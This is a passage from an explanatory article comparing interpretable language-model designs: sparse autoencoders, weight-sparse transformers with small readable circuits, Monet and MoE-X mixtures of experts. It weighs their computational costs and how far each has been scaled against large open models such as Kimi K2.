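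Autoencoders also take computation, but only while someone is using them. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and token vectors of 2,304 numbers, so computing 65,536 features in every layer takes about 3.9 billion multiplications per token, more than the model itself needs. An analyst who studies one layer on a sample of text needs a small fraction of that, whereas Monet requires extra computation for every token users send. Ordinary mixtures of experts would avoid both kinds of extra computation if their experts are as readable as *The Expert Strikes Back* argues, since its method doesn't require a trained autoencoder.

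### Paying for sparse weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a more compute-intensive way to train readable models. The method limits the connections between neurons instead of the number of active experts. After each training step, it keeps the largest entries in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it kept half of the weights, for example, a neuron with weights of 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.7 would end up with 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read and change only a few numbers in the token vector, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

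They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do it while everything else stayed frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models with the same prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the answer to the end of the string.

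These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. Chips are built to multiply full matrices, so scattered zeros save little time. Training still computes gradients for all the weights, and many neurons end up never firing. Gao and colleagues expect these models will never approach the efficiency of dense ones.

Chaudhari and colleagues argue that their toy mixtures of experts challenge the view that interpretability and capability are fundamentally in tension. In the weight-sparse models, the two do conflict at any fixed size, because zeroing more weights shrinks the circuits but worsens prediction. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. Longer training also improves prediction but generally makes the circuits larger, whereas in Yang and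 colleagues' chess model it made the neurons more readable.

The extra computation produces weight-sparse circuits that show how one unit affects the next, whereas Monet's routing scores show when an expert acts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But on harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions.

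They suggest combining the two approaches in a weight-sparse mixture of experts. Skipping experts would reduce computation, and the model might be able to keep more weights without mixing concepts, because each token would use only some of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Extracting circuits would again require a separate analysis tool, which would introduce its own errors in translating between the dense and sparse models.

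### How large the models are

The largest model trained from scratch with any of these designs is a Monet model with 4.1 billion parameters. MoE-X medium stores less than half as many. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* states in its ICML 2026 abstract that keeping weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge.

Some other designs exist only at very small scale. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 559 million parameters, 29 million of them active. Its main training text has only 103 million tokens. Starting training with two active experts per token instead of one left no expert unused but slightly lowered the interpretability scores.

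Open mixture-of-experts models are far larger than these designs. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of training computation. By that measure, Kimi K2 used about 1,200 times as much as the largest Monet, and even OLMoE, a small model by current standards, used about 16 times as much.

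This distance matters more for Monet than one would guess from its modest gap to Llama, because the largest open models are no longer dense. Unlike them, Monet can't store more knowledge without computing more for each token. A Monet model with as many parameters as Kimi K2 would need about 30 times as much computation per token. Skipping idle half-experts would reduce the extra computation but not eliminate it.

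Like other sparse mixtures of experts, MoE-X runs only a few experts for each token, so the compute it needs doesn't prevent it from scaling up. But Yang and colleagues tested it with only eight experts per layer, while large mixtures now often have hundreds. With that many, its router would have to rank all of them by predicted sparsity, and the sparsest might have nearly the same scores.
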